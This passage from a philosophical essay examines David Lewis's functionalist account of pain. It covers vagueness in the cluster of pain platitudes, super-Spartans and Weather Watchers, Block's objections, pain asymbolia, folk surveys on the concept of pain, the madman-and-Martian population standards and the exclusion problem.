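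The human state passes easily, but the octopus's state passes only if it causes both distress and a wish for it to stop. This doubt comes from ignorance, and an investigator could resolve it by finding out whether the state has both effects. Vagueness is a different problem because it would remain even if the investigator knew everything about the octopus. If the state scored six, it would pass if "most" meant at least six but fail if "most" meant at least eight, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which threshold is right.

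Super-Spartans fail with a score of five, although by hypothesis they are in pain. The list is unfair to them because half of it describes outward signs, with no allowance for their reasons for suppressing them. Lewis's form for a platitude begins with a person's combination of mental states. A better version of the platitude about groaning is therefore that pain causes groaning unless one has a stronger wish to hide it, which is just as well known as the original. If the same exception is added to all five outward signs, the super-Spartans score ten. The X-worlders, who also suppress talk of pain, score four on the original list but ten if the exception also covers what they say. Mentioning the wish doesn't make the definition circular, because Lewis defines pain and the wish together.

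The amended platitudes have to describe what a super-Spartan *would* do without the wish to hide pain. Super-Spartans always have that wish, so if the platitudes described only what they actually do, any of their states, even digestion, would satisfy them. Putnam's convert, who begins to groan after giving up the ideology, is evidence that the others would groan too.

The table gives every platitude equal weight, but Lewis's method doesn't require this. He allowed some platitudes to stand outside the cluster, as conditions that every candidate must meet. Of the 386 conjunctions, 130 leave out the platitude about distress, so a state that never distresses anyone could count as pain unless distress is a separate requirement. Philosophers would still have to decide which platitudes are essential, and common usage may not settle that either.

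### Near misses and ties

If Lewis's detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17, when Y really went at 11:37, his story is true of nobody, but it is nearly true of three people. Lewis called these three a *near-realization* of the story. He thought that the names in the story should refer to its nearest realization, provided that it is near enough and no other is equally near. He did not define nearness, which he described as "hard to analyze, but easy to understand".

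Requiring a state to satisfy a minimum number of platitudes about pain would not be enough without also ranking states by how many they satisfy. Suppose two states in the human brain meet the minimum, one satisfying nine platitudes and the other seven. Under Lewis's uniqueness clause, "pain" would then name nothing, even though the first state is clearly the better candidate. If "pain" instead names whichever state satisfies the most platitudes, it names the first.

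The ranking doesn't help if two states tie, which can easily happen with a short list. When someone breaks an ankle, a signal travels up the spinal cord before the brain goes into state N. Injury causes the signal, and the signal causes everything that N causes, because it causes N. Both states therefore score ten. Few people would accept that "pain" names nothing, as Lewis's 1972 rule would then imply, or that it is ambiguous between a brain state and a spinal signal, as his later view would imply.

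Adding an eleventh platitude, about anaesthetics, would break this tie in favour of N. People know that a patient under a fully effective general anaesthetic feels no pain during surgery, although signals from the wound can still travel up the spinal cord. But N may have earlier and later stages a fraction of a second apart, and probably no platitude distinguishes them.

### Simmering and boiling

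By 1994, Lewis had a general account of such cases, which he called *semantic indecision*. Speakers have never decided exactly which of several similar things a word refers to, although each of those things may be definite. His example was "dephlogisticated air", an old name for oxygen. Chemists who used the name explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which they thought this gas lacked. Phlogiston doesn't exist, and Lewis supposed it was indeterminate whether the name refers to oxygen or to nothing. He thought that common-sense psychology was in far better shape than the phlogiston theory, and that some states therefore deserve the name "pain" well enough, even if none deserves it perfectly.

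Lewis also treated "water" as a cluster concept. Its conditions include being liquid, colourless and odourless, supporting life, being a natural kind, being abundant around here, and being what many people call "water". Philosophers have imagined a distant planet on which another chemical meets many but not all of these conditions. Lewis thought speakers are undecided about whether to call that chemical water, and can happily follow whichever usage the person they're talking to prefers.

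Lewis argued that vagueness about which creatures are in pain does not count against reducing the mind to something physical. A critic may object that if the physical facts settle everything, they should settle whether a borderline creature is in pain. Lewis replied that the same argument would show that boiling is not a physical process. There is no exact point at which water stops simmering and starts to boil, yet nobody thinks that boiling is anything more than the behaviour of water molecules.

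Lewis added a longer reply in three parts. First, if the physical facts settle mental facts as far as anything does, two physically identical worlds will also leave the same mental facts unsettled. Second, where a simple classification is vague, a subtler one will apply. It may be indefinite whether you love someone, yet definite that you are in a certain equivocal state of mind. Third, if all indeterminacy comes from semantic indecision, people can't create an irreducible mental thing just by failing to decide which physical thing they are talking about.

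This is a good defence of reduction, and it deals well with the stages of N. Someone in pain goes through all of them within a moment, so it rarely matters which one the word names. The comparison with boiling works less well for an octopus that satisfies about half of the platitudes. Lewis held that having pain and feeling pain are the same, so if it is indeterminate whether the octopus has pain, it is also indeterminate whether it feels any. Usage can leave it undecided whether a pan is boiling, but many people find it hard to believe that the same could be true of whether something hurts. Lewis would say that the definite facts are the detailed ones about what the octopus's state does. His opponents think that these facts leave out whether the octopus feels pain.

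Philosophers have since used a similar idea in a dispute about consciousness in general. Illusionists say that consciousness, in the sense of how experiences feel, does not exist, while other physicalists say it does. Brown and Papineau argue in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism* that the two sides agree entirely about what the world contains and disagree only because the word "conscious" is indeterminate. If this is right, some disputes about whether a creature feels pain may also be about words.

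### Block's dilemma

If functionalists loosen the pain-role to include more creatures, they may also include things that have no minds. Block calls a theory *liberal* if it attributes mental states to things that don't have them, and *chauvinist* if it denies them to things that do. He argues that every version of functionalism he knows has one fault or the other.

Block's miniature theory of pain and worry is too liberal. An engineer could build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a tape-recorded "ouch" and two states connected in the right way, and it would satisfy the theory without feeling anything. Adding more platitudes to the theory would exclude this machine, but not his best-known example, a body that looks human from the outside but has a head full of little men. Lights show the men what the sense organs are receiving, buttons operate the muscles, and a card on the wall shows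 the current state. Each man has one simple job, such as pressing a certain button and changing the card to "M" if it reads "G" and a certain light comes on. Together the men follow a machine table that describes a real person.

Block thinks there is good reason to doubt that this system feels anything. He admits that this is an intuition, and that grey brain tissue does not seem an obvious place for feelings either. But people know from their own case that creatures with brains have feelings, and nobody has similar evidence about heads full of little men. A functionalist can reply that this lack of evidence justifies uncertainty about whether the system is in pain, but does not justify denying that it is.

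Lewis's cluster also makes it harder to tell similar states apart. Block points out that some pairs of different mental states may be alike with respect to most platitudes. Pain and nausea may be such a pair. Nausea causes distress, a wish for it to stop, groaning and a pained face, interrupts what one is doing, and makes people hold their stomachs. It therefore satisfies six of the ten platitudes and qualifies as pain. Ranking the candidates solves this in humans, because they have another state that satisfies all ten. But in a species that could feel nothing worse than nausea, nausea might satisfy more platitudes than any other state and would then count as pain.

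One way to make the role stricter is to take it from scientific psychology rather than common sense, a view Block calls *psychofunctionalism*. One advantage is that scientists can distinguish sensations that have no platitudes of their own, such as the taste of tannin in wine. They can also deal with cases that common sense ignores. Block imagines that surgeons remove a person's brain for cleaning while it controls the body by radio, and that an accident then destroys the body. Platitudes about wincing are of little use for deciding whether the brain is in pain, but a psychologist could count nerve impulses as its inputs and outputs.

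A role taken from human psychology, however, would exclude too many creatures. Block describes Martians who enjoy our films, read our philosophy journals and behave roughly as we do. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently, for example by storing many facts that human minds would calculate. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that Martians have no thoughts or enjoyments. A universal psychology that covered every creature with a mind would avoid the problem, and he allows that one might be possible. But researchers would first have to decide which creatures to include, and he expects that many possible organisms would be indeterminate cases.

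Inputs and outputs raise the same difficulty. Describing outputs as movements of arms and legs excludes snakes. If the description requires only *some* inputs and outputs, Block argues, a rich enough sheik could arrange the economy of Bolivia so that it had the functional organization of a person, and nobody should conclude that the economy was in pain. Block claims only that functionalists now have to suggest a description that includes creatures like snakes and excludes systems like the economy, not that the difficulty refutes functionalism.

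Lewis later suggested a way to describe behaviour that is less tied to the human body. Kicking a ball to a teammate, for example, is moving in a way that would have sent a ball to a teammate if both had been suitably placed. Lewis pointed out that ordinary people can recognize this description as correct, and that it would fit a space alien of any shape with some sort of foot. Pulling away could similarly be described as moving in a way that would have reduced the body's contact with something harmful if it had been touching the body. This covers snakes and octopuses, but not Block's example of a badly burned patient who can communicate only by changing the electrical activity of their brain.

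Block's examples show that common sense may not specify the pain-role in enough detail. A functionalist can add detail from human psychology, but must then explain why that detail should apply to other creatures.

### Pain that people do not mind

In some patients, important parts of the pain-role occur without others. People with *pain asymbolia* still call what they feel pain, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain*, it does not feel unpleasant to them, and they show none of the usual bodily, emotional or behavioural signs of unpleasantness. Block cites similar reports from patients after frontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain. These patients typically said they still had pains but were no longer bothered by them. They could recognize a pinprick as sharp, but often had little or no desire to avoid it.

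Unlike super-Spartans, these patients are not hiding anything. The state of a person with asymbolia satisfies only three of the ten platitudes: injury causes it, it causes the belief that one is in pain, and it makes one say so when asked. Adding exceptions for people who wish to hide their pain doesn't raise this number. Yet the lobotomy patients had felt ordinary pain before their operations and presumably knew what they were comparing, which is some reason to accept their use of the word "pain".

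Scientists' official definition of pain doesn't clearly settle whether asymbolia counts. In 1979 the International Association for the Study of Pain defined pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience. It added in its notes that experiences that resemble pain but are not unpleasant should not be called pain, which would exclude asymbolia. But it also recommended that clinicians accept an experience as pain if patients regard it as pain and report it in the same ways as pain from tissue damage. The Association was thinking of patients without tissue damage, and did not say what to do when someone reports a pain that is not unpleasant.

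Block suggested that each pain may have two components, a felt quality and a functional state. On this view, behaviourists and functionalists have concentrated on the functional state, and philosophers who think that people learn what pain is from their own case have concentrated on the felt quality. A functionalist can accept a similar division without Block's felt quality. One state might make people recognize and report pain, while another makes them mind it, and in most people injury causes both. Together they play the whole pain-role, so Lewis could identify ordinary pain with the combination. Whether the first state is still pain when it occurs alone would be a matter of semantic indecision. But the patients don't seem undecided, since they call it pain.

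### What ordinary speakers mean by "pain"

Lewis did not test his hypothesis about what mental words mean, but researchers have since asked ordinary speakers about pain and found less agreement than a list of platitudes would suggest. Kevin Reuter and Justin Sytsma argue from their surveys that people think of pain as a property of a damaged part of the body, distinct from the feeling of pain, so that a pain can exist unfelt. Emma Borg, Nat Hansen, Richard Harrison and Tim Salomons instead found that people treated pain as mental after reading some stories and as bodily after reading others. They call this the *polyeidic* view, from the Greek for "many ideas".

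Borg, Fisher and colleagues (2021), in *Pain priors, polyeidism, and predictive power*, describe a pilot study of whether individuals also lean consistently towards a mental or a bodily view of pain. They asked people recruited online to rate their agreement with 60 statements on a scale from 1 to 7, and analysed the answers of 69 participants. Most participants' average scores were close to the midpoint between the two views. Only a handful leaned clearly towards the mental view, and one or two towards the bodily view. With so few participants, these figures are only a first indication.

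People tended to agree with the statement "All pains hurt" (average 5.32). They agreed about as strongly (average about 5.5) that when someone is distracted from a pain, the pain is still there but the person doesn't notice it. These answers seem to conflict, unless people meant only that every pain hurts at some time. Answers also depend on the wording. Borg and colleagues report that when Reuter and Sytsma let people choose whether "all", "most", "some" or "no" pains hurt, only a minority chose "all", although it was the most popular answer.

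The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also finds both ideas in common sense, but treats the mental one as dominant. If pain were a condition of the thigh, a man with an injured thigh would still be in pain after taking a completely effective painkiller, which sounds wrong. A distracted person, by contrast, can usually notice the pain again as soon as the distraction ends. People may call a pain unnoticed for that reason, without believing in pains that nobody ever feels.

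The bodily idea of pain gives Lewis another candidate for the pain-role. The damage in an injured thigh causes distress, groaning and the belief that one is in pain, just as N does. It fails only the platitude that injury causes pain, because it is the injury. Platitudes about painkillers would also count against it, because a painkiller can stop the distress without repairing the damage. The belief that an unnoticed pain is still there would count in its favour, and against Lewis's view that having pain is the same as feeling it. If common sense includes both that belief and the belief that pain exists only when someone feels it, no state can satisfy every platitude, and a plain conjunction of them would be true of nothing. A state could still satisfy most of them, which is all that Lewis's cluster requires.

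## Which population sets the standard for a creature's pain

Lewis's cluster lets a state count as pain even if some platitudes about pain are false. His word "typically" also allows for a few individuals whose pains have none of the usual effects, or none of the usual causes, even if every platitude is true of people in general. Lewis then has to say which population "typically" refers to, and his answer determines whether someone who shows no sign of pain is in pain.

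### Exceptions to the typical role

In *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, Lewis argued that typical cases are enough to settle which state an experience is. Once physiologists have found that state, they can describe it in other terms, such as which neurons are firing, and look for it in people who behave unusually. A bicycle lock works the same way. If its slots are aligned but rust has jammed it, a gentle pull won't open it, but it is still unlocked because it is in the state that lets other locks of its design open.

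A behaviourist doesn't believe in any such further state. Lewis thought this left behaviourists with two poor options. They could search for behavioural conditions that are met in every case of pain and in no other. Conditions that almost fit are easy to find, but covering the last few cases makes the definition too complicated for ordinary speakers to know. Or they could treat behaviour as a mere criterion of pain, but then even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour would create only a presumption that they are in pain.

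Lewis thought that a behaviourist could never account for the perfect actor or the total paralytic. He stipulated that the pretence or paralysis will last for the rest of the person's life whatever happens, because of regularities as lawlike as any the behaviourist relies on. The behaviourist therefore can't say that the paralytic would writhe if a surgeon repaired his spinal cord, since Lewis has ruled out anything that would restore his movement.

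In 1994 Lewis added the case of a resolute deceiver, who is disposed to behave, whatever happens, as if his mental states were different from what they are. This description also fits an X-worlder, though the X-worlder has different reasons. Lewis thought that if someone's supposed mental states constantly violate the principles of common-sense psychology, at some point they no longer deserve their names. He conceded that behaviourism had been right to this extent, and called the location of that point a matter of semantic indecision.

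Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, gave a less controversial example of an exception. A hardware state of a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. Suppose a manufacturing defect gives the state different effects in one 58C. Someone who examined only this calculator would have no reason to interpret the state as storing that number. Lewis thought it right to say that the number is still in register 17, because the state represents that number in 58Cs generally.

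### The madman and the Martian

"Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980) extends this treatment to pain. Lewis's madman is a human whose pain has unusual causes and effects. In the description Elliott quotes, moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes the pain, which helps him concentrate on mathematics and, when intense, makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers. He has no wish to prevent it or get rid of it. The Martian reacts to injury much as humans do, but his mind is hydraulic, and the inflation of cavities in his feet plays the pain-role.

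Lewis wanted a theory on which both could be in pain. A simple functionalist must deny that the madman is, since no state of his plays the pain-role in him. An identity theorist who equates pain with a human neural state must deny that the Martian is. Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, describes Lewis's solution as a functionalist account of pain for a population combined with an identity theory for its members. It has two steps:

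- A state is pain *for a population* if, with few exceptions, whenever a member is in that state, the state has the causes and effects in the pain-role.
- An individual is in pain if they are in the state that is pain for the *appropriate population*.

The madman is therefore in pain when he is in neural state N, because N plays the pain-role in humans generally, and the Martian is in pain when his foot cavities inflate. Lewis listed four considerations that make a population appropriate for a given creature:

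1. The population is humankind, whose word "pain" is.
2. The creature belongs to the population.
3. The creature is not exceptional in it.
4. The population is a natural kind, such as a species.

Humankind meets all four conditions for an ordinary human and all but the third for the madman. The Martian species meets all but the first for the Martian. Lewis thought that the three conditions met outweigh the one failed for both the madman and the Martian. But he did not fully compare these populations with their rivals. Humankind still meets two conditions for the Martian, for example, because it remains a natural kind. Alward assumes that the four conditions have roughly equal weight and that the population that meets the most of them sets the standard.

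| Creature | Population | Conditions met | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | Humans | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Madman | Humans | 1, 2, 4 | 3 |
| | Humans mad in the same way | 2, 3 | 2 |
| Martian | Martians | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| | Humans | 1, 4 | 2 |
| Mad Martian | Martians | 2, 4 | 2 |
| | Humans | 1, 4 | 2 |
| | Martians mad in the same way | 2, 3 | 2 |

The inflation of the mad Martian's foot cavities has unusual causes and effects. Lewis was inclined to say that the Martian is in pain when they inflate, provided that the second and fourth conditions together outweigh either of the others by itself. But Alward shows that three populations tie, so Lewis's theory gives no reason to judge the mad Martian by Martian standards.

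Dropping the first and third conditions would break this tie but create another. If humans belonged to a larger genus in which a different state plays the pain-role, an ordinary human would belong to two natural kinds, the human species and the genus. These would tie even for someone whose pain is entirely normal.

Alward's other suggestion is to keep the first and third conditions but give them less weight. He then argues that each would have to outweigh the other. The first must outweigh the third because the madman might belong to a larger genus in which N typically does what it does in him. Humankind and the genus would both contain him and be natural kinds, so only the first condition favours humankind. But the third must outweigh the first in the case of an intelligent robot. The population of similarly designed robots contains it and does not make it exceptional, but is not a natural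 kind, while humankind meets the first and fourth conditions.

This last step assumes that a creature's belonging to a population counts for no more than the population's being a natural kind. If membership counts for more, there is no contradiction. Suppose membership scores 4, being humankind and being a natural kind score 2 each, and being unexceptional scores 1. The robot's own design then outscores humankind 5 to 4, and the madman's species outscores the genus 8 to 7. The mad Martian's species scores 6, compared with 4 for humankind and 5 for the mad Martians. It is reasonable for membership to count most, since it is odd to judge a creature by a group it doesn't belong to.

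These scores still give the wrong result for a defective robot, because its own design scores 4 and the group of robots with the same defect scores 5. Lewis treated the 58C calculator as the relevant kind for a defective 58C, although no natural process produced it, which suggests counting designs as kinds. If they count, the defective robot's design scores 6, which is higher than the group's score. The theory can therefore give Lewis's verdicts on all of these creatures, but the weights were chosen to fit those verdicts and don't explain why they are correct.

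### A whole species of super-Spartans

Lewis's theory easily accounts for super-Spartans who form a small community of humans. Humankind meets three of his conditions for being the population that sets the standard for their pain, while their own community meets only two because it is not a natural kind. If they are in N, they are in pain for the same reason as the madman.

The difficult case is a species whose members all hide their pain. Their species meets the second, third and fourth conditions, as the Martian species does for an ordinary Martian, so it sets the standard for them. A member who keeps still after an injury is typical of the species, so Lewis can't treat that member as an exception. If the pain-role includes groaning and wincing, no state typically plays the whole role in these creatures, although by hypothesis they are in pain. Lewis wrote in the 1983 postscript that a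 mental state can fail to play its role, but "such failures cannot be too common".

Elliott argues that common-sense psychology contains both *interpretive* generalizations, such as "someone who shows pain is typically in pain," and *predictive* ones, such as "someone in pain typically shows it." Only the interpretive one is true of an almost-super-Spartan, who sometimes cries out when he stubs his toe but otherwise hides his pain. The reverse holds for a perfect actor who constantly fakes pain and is seldom in it. Lewis's 1980 definition covers only predictive generalizations, so it leaves out the one that is true of the almost-super-Spartan. Adding interpretive generalizations gives a species of almost-super-Spartans a partial claim to be in pain, but it doesn't help a species that never shows pain.

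A better reply is to use conditional platitudes, which make an exception for a stronger wish to hide pain. Silent members of the species conform to these platitudes, however many such members there are. Physical generalizations are often conditional in this way, and they can hold even when an interfering factor is present everywhere. On a planet with a very thick atmosphere, everything might drift down slowly, but a physicist could still say how fast each object would fall without the air.

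A critic may ask what makes it true that the members would groan without the wish to hide pain, if none of them has ever been without it. Lewis included possible as well as actual members of a kind in the population, so he can appeal to a possible convert like Putnam's. But the investigator also needs a reason to call the second inner state a wish to hide pain, since a state that always blocks groaning could be a simple muscular reflex. The state is more plausibly a wish if it works with the creature's beliefs, for example by making him practise his calm expression when he expects an injury.

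The functionalist can also rely on effects inside the mind. In 1966 Lewis said that people can introspect an experience because it reliably causes further experiences directed at it. Pain typically distracts X-worlders, makes them believe that they are in pain and makes them want it to stop. An X-worlder may even act on that wish when he can do so without revealing his pain, perhaps by taking a longer path around some thorns and praising the view to hide his reason.

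Under this reply, the definition can still serve its purpose because it does not depend only on hidden states. X-worlders hide only their pain. They look for food when they are hungry, and their beliefs about the weather affect what they wear, so investigators can identify many of their beliefs and desires in the usual way. Investigators can then find the state that disturbs these other states after an injury. This becomes harder as the creatures hide more of their mental life.

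Elliott's reading of "with few exceptions" also favours the species. He points out that Lewis's phrase could mean that almost everyone in pain shows all of its effects, or that everyone in pain shows almost all of them. The first would require people to be unrealistically uniform, and the second would rule out rare but extreme cases like the total paralytic. Elliott therefore combines them, so that almost everyone in pain shows almost all of the effects. This allows the whole species to lack a few of the effects, and whether it lacks too many depends on how much of the pain-role is inward.

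A less promising reply is to place the species in a wider population in which silence is rare. The super-Spartans might belong to the same genus as humans, or their ancestors might have groaned. This wider group meets only the second and fourth of Lewis's conditions, because the silent species is exceptional in it. The species itself meets three, so it sets the standard if the conditions count equally. The reply would also help only if the super-Spartans shared their relatives' pain-state, so it would not cover super-Spartans with hydraulic minds and no relatives who express pain.

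Lewis could instead widen the population to include possible members who lack the ideology. But in a passage about humans that Elliott quotes, he extended the population into other possible worlds "only to an extent that does not make the actual majority exceptional". If the same limit applies to other species, he can't include so many groaning super-Spartans that the actual ones become unusual. A few possible converts would still be enough to test the conditional platitudes, because those generalizations don't require most of the population to groan.

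Elliott mentions another way to understand roles, which doesn't depend on counting cases. A state might play a role because it has the *function* of producing certain effects, even if it seldom produces them. An acorn's function, for example, is to become an oak, though most acorns never do. On this view, a super-Spartan's state might have the function of causing cries for help, even though he always suppresses them. But if his ancestors have suppressed such cries for millions of years, the state may have lost this function. It could still have the function of making him avoid injury.

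Finally, Lewis could accept that the members of such a species are not in pain. Since he equated having pain with feeling it, he would have to say that their injuries don't hurt, even though X-worlders privately think that they can barely stand it. This conclusion is unattractive, and he doesn't need it, because conditional platitudes and inner effects together let him count Putnam's super-Spartans as being in pain without appealing to a wider population, as long as the creatures have beliefs and desires that somehow affect what they do.

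### Magnetic fields and Weather Watchers

Putnam also imagines a species whose members feel pain only in a magnetic field. Here the causes of pain are unusual instead of the effects. Again the whole species is unusual, so Lewis can't treat its members as exceptions to what is typical of them. Making the platitude about injury conditional doesn't help either, because injury doesn't cause these creatures pain even though nothing prevents it from doing so.

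Here Lewis's cluster is more useful. If the creatures hate the state that the field produces, complain about it and try to get out of the field, that state fails only the first of the ten platitudes in the earlier table. They may also have a state that is caused by injury and makes them protect the wound without distress, but it fits far fewer of the platitudes, so it is a worse candidate for pain. If the species then becomes super-Spartan, conditional platitudes cover the missing outward signs, as they do for other super-Spartans, so the combined case adds no new kind of failure.

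Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are much harder for Lewis because they have no dispositions to behave. A rooted adult Weather Watcher in pain is not hiding it, and would not groan if his wishes changed. The conditional platitudes about groaning are therefore false of him. Lewis can count a totally paralyzed human as being in pain by the standard of other humans, but the same condition is normal for adult Weather Watchers.

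Young Weather Watchers move about, and Lewis's populations include their members at different times. He might therefore say that a state is pain in the adults because it plays the pain-role in the young. This works only if the adults and the young have the same state, and if the young make up enough of the population for the adults to be exceptions. If Weather Watchers spend a few weeks moving and several centuries rooted, the adult condition is typical.

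Lewis could also rely on the parts of the causal role that remain. Clouds still cause a Weather Watcher's visual experiences, which cause beliefs about the weather, and a physiologist could in principle trace these connections. But without any link to action, it is hard to say what makes one state a hope for sunshine and another a dread of it. Similarly, a state that injury causes and that holds the creature's attention might be pain or fascination. The difference would have to lie in how the state affects the creature's other feelings and desires, and those have no connection to action either.

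Galen Strawson would say that the difference lies in what the creature experiences. In *Mental Reality*, he defines a mental being as an experiencing being, one for which there is something it is like to be it, or whose present structure makes it capable of experience. This definition does not mention behaviour. But Strawson says he is expounding an intuition there, not offering an argument, so Lewis can reject it. If Weather Watchers are possible, they are still a better counterexample to Lewis than super-Spartans, because they lack the connections to behaviour that his replies depend on.

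### Pain that depends on other people

Judging creatures by a population also has an odd consequence in less exotic cases, because it can make whether someone is in pain depend on how other people's bodies work. Elliott reports an objection that the philosopher Joseph Owens raised in 1986. In his example, Mary is in a physical state, P₁, and could have lived in different communities with the same body. In some communities P₁ plays the pain-role in the people around her, and in others P₂ does. Lewis seems committed to saying that she is in pain in the first communities but not in the second. Owens took this as a reason to reject the theory.

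Suppose that state N plays the pain-role in most humans but has the causes and effects of hunger in a few. One of the few is in N, so on Lewis's theory he is in pain. If he killed everyone outside his small group, N would play the role of hunger in all the remaining humans. On Lewis's theory, the deaths of distant strangers would then turn the man's pain into hunger, and so change how he felt, without any change in his nervous system.

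Lewis can answer that the relevant population is everyone who ever lives, including the dead, so a massacre doesn't immediately make the murdered majority exceptional. But future people would then count too. If the killer's group had enough descendants, they would eventually outnumber all the humans in whom N played the pain-role, and it would turn out that the killer had never been in pain. Whether he is in pain now would then depend on events centuries later, which is little better than having it depend on a massacre.

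Elliott prefers a population that includes many possible people from worlds close to the actual one. In his example, only four people are ever in a certain mental state. The same physical state plays that mental state's role in three of them, including Lennie, but not in the fourth, Slim, who has always been odd. If a scientist on a remote island made a dozen clones of Slim, the odd cases would become the majority, yet it seems absurd that this should change Lennie's mental state. It doesn't change if the population also includes these people as they are in the many nearby worlds without clones. The same approach preserves the killer's pain, and it answers Owens as long as the communities he imagines are close enough possibilities to share one population.

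It also allows for a lone madman, the only person in a world who is ever in pain, whose pain is abnormal by the standard of people in nearby worlds. Lewis's limit on the population appears to exclude him, because he alone makes up the actual majority. Elliott therefore thinks the limit is a mistake. Without it, the chance makeup of the population matters much less, but pain still depends on more than the sufferer's own state.

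In 1983, Lewis admitted that he saw no acceptable way to fully respect two intuitions he held: that a mental state can occasionally fail to play its role, as in the case of a defective calculator, and that a person's mental states are intrinsic to that person. As a compromise, he proposed that the madman's state is intrinsic to him but is pain partly because of a fact about others of his kind. In "Reduction of Mind", Lewis accepted a similar limit for beliefs and desires. Exact duplicates are guaranteed to share the basic content of these states only if they live under the same laws of nature and belong to the same kind.

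It is unclear whether this compromise is worth making. The alternative is an individualistic functionalism, which considers only what a creature's states do, or would do, in that creature. Such a theory has to deny that the madman is in pain, but it can still attribute pain to super-Spartans, by appealing to conditional platitudes and inner effects, and to a paralytic whose pain still distresses him. The madman is the least convincing of these cases. He doesn't mind his pain, and nothing that usually hurts people causes it. Patients with asymbolia don't mind their pain either, but injury causes it and they recognize it as pain. They give some support to the idea that pain can occur without distress, but hardly any to the idea that it can occur without any of its usual causes and effects.

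### Indeterminate cases

Elliott's argument about Lennie and George raises a different problem, which is that the theory allows the line between being in pain and not being in pain to be redrawn around any individual. An obvious repair is to prefer the division with the fewest exceptions. In the example of the six mice, this selects the sensible division, which has none.

Elliott rejects this repair because it implies that the madman is not in pain. Suppose Karl is in N, which plays the pain-role in almost everyone but not in him. Define a new state that is exactly like N except that Karl's way of being in N doesn't count. The new state has one fewer exception, so it is a better candidate for pain, and Karl is not in it. The same redefinition works for anyone whose states play unusual roles. Whether someone is in pain then depends again on the roles their states play in them, which is the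 individualism Lewis introduced populations to avoid.

Preferring natural states protects Karl, because the new state is artificial. But Elliott worries that a role may not have a single natural state. After an injury, a brain region that normally processes one sense can take over another. If the most natural state is the one that most people use, people with reorganized brains might not count as seeing, although they see perfectly well. Elliott thinks that balancing naturalness against having few exceptions might avoid both errors, but this would still require an account of what makes one bodily state more natural than another. If naturalness depends only on how people tend to group things, then what someone feels would depend partly on how other people classify things. Elliott doubts that anyone has a precise objective account of naturalness.

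He accepts indeterminacy in rare cases and doesn't conclude that Lewis's approach is wrong. Indeterminacy would be disastrous only if it extended to what most ordinary people feel. A defender of Lewis can go further and treat some indeterminacy as a merit. The theory uses several standards, which agree about ordinary people and ordinary Martians but can conflict about a mad Martian or a creature whose species is splitting in two. People also hesitate to say whether such creatures are in pain. A theory with a single test, such as being in N, would give a definite answer and leave that hesitation unexplained.

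Lewis wrote that his criteria could not settle every hard case. If several kinds have an equal claim to be someone's kind and give conflicting results, he held, the person's mental states are indeterminate to that extent. One could then attribute only the states on which all the standards agree or, more daringly, every state that any of them assigns. A mad Martian with inflated feet is not definitely in pain under the first policy, but under the second he is in pain, and perhaps also in whatever state the inflation counts as by the standard of Martians who are mad in the same way.

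Hesitation is weaker evidence than this defence needs, because people also hesitate when there is a definite answer they don't know. Strawson thinks we are in this position with very simple animals. On his view, any experience, however faint, is definitely an experience, just as any number greater than zero is positive, however small. So there is always a fact about whether a creature is capable of experience. If he is right, it can't be indeterminate whether a mad Martian feels anything at all, though it could still be indeterminate whether the feeling is pain or something else, such as hunger.

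## Whether all pains share one property

If pain is neural state N in humans and a different state, O, in octopuses, philosophers still have to say what makes both of them pain. Pober (2022) calls this the generality problem for theories that identify human pain with one physical type and dog pain with another. Role functionalists and Lewis agree that N and O are both pain because each plays the pain-role in its own kind of creature. They disagree about whether this gives humans and octopuses a shared property that causes anything, and whether "pain" names that property.

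For role functionalists, pain is the shared property of having some state or other that plays the pain-role. A human and an octopus can then be in pain in exactly the same sense, and a general science of pain would have a single subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why this might matter with an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. A pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a phone booth and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows what he has seen and what he wants can predict that he will dial another 1. Someone who looked only at his neurons and muscles would miss the generalization behind this prediction, because countless different neural events could amount to recognizing an accident or remembering the emergency number. Similarly, a role functionalist can say of all creatures, whatever their physical makeup, that those who are in pain and believe a pill will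 stop it tend to take the pill.

### Fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora

Lewis called the shared property "being in pain" to distinguish it from pain itself, and in 1994 he argued that it is too disjunctive to cause anything. A creature has it if it is a human in state N, or an octopus in state O, or a Martian with inflated foot cavities, and so on for every possible kind of creature. Since pain plays the pain-role and this property can't, the property isn't pain.

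Lewis compared the shared property to a property of cooked meat. If someone fries meat in Footscray, a suburb of Melbourne, the frying cooks it. The meat also has the property of being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora, another suburb, but it would be absurd to count this as a second cause of its cooking. Lewis thought it would be even worse to say that the shared property makes a man groan, because that property is a much longer and more miscellaneous disjunction. N has already made him groan, so adding the shared property would count the cause twice. He considered the role functionalists' mistake superficial, since they have the right properties in mind and only give them the wrong names.

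A role functionalist can object that Lewis's disjunction is unusually silly because the suburb makes no difference to the meat. "The meat is done because it got hot enough" is a good explanation that covers both frying and boiling. But fried and boiled meat do share a temperature. If N and O share only their role, a closer comparison would be "the meat cooked because something happened to it that cooks meat."

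### Whether the higher-level property does any work

Philosophers call the general difficulty the *exclusion problem*, and Beebee states it for pain. Suppose that being in pain has several realizers, P₁, P₂ and P₃, even within one kind of creature. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, whichever realizer is present is enough in the circumstances to make the creature say "ouch". The higher-level property of being in pain then seems to play no causal role. Lewis avoids the problem because he identifies pain in humans with the realizer, but role functionalists have to answer it.

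One answer is that higher-level properties explain things that lower-level ones don't. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, discusses Putnam's example of a rigid round peg, one inch across, that won't go through a square hole with a one-inch diagonal. A physicist could describe every particle in the peg and the board, but a particle description of a metal peg wouldn't cover glass or wooden ones. An explanation in terms of rigidity and shape covers all three. The particle description can, however, explain why the peg is rigid or what happens if it crumbles.

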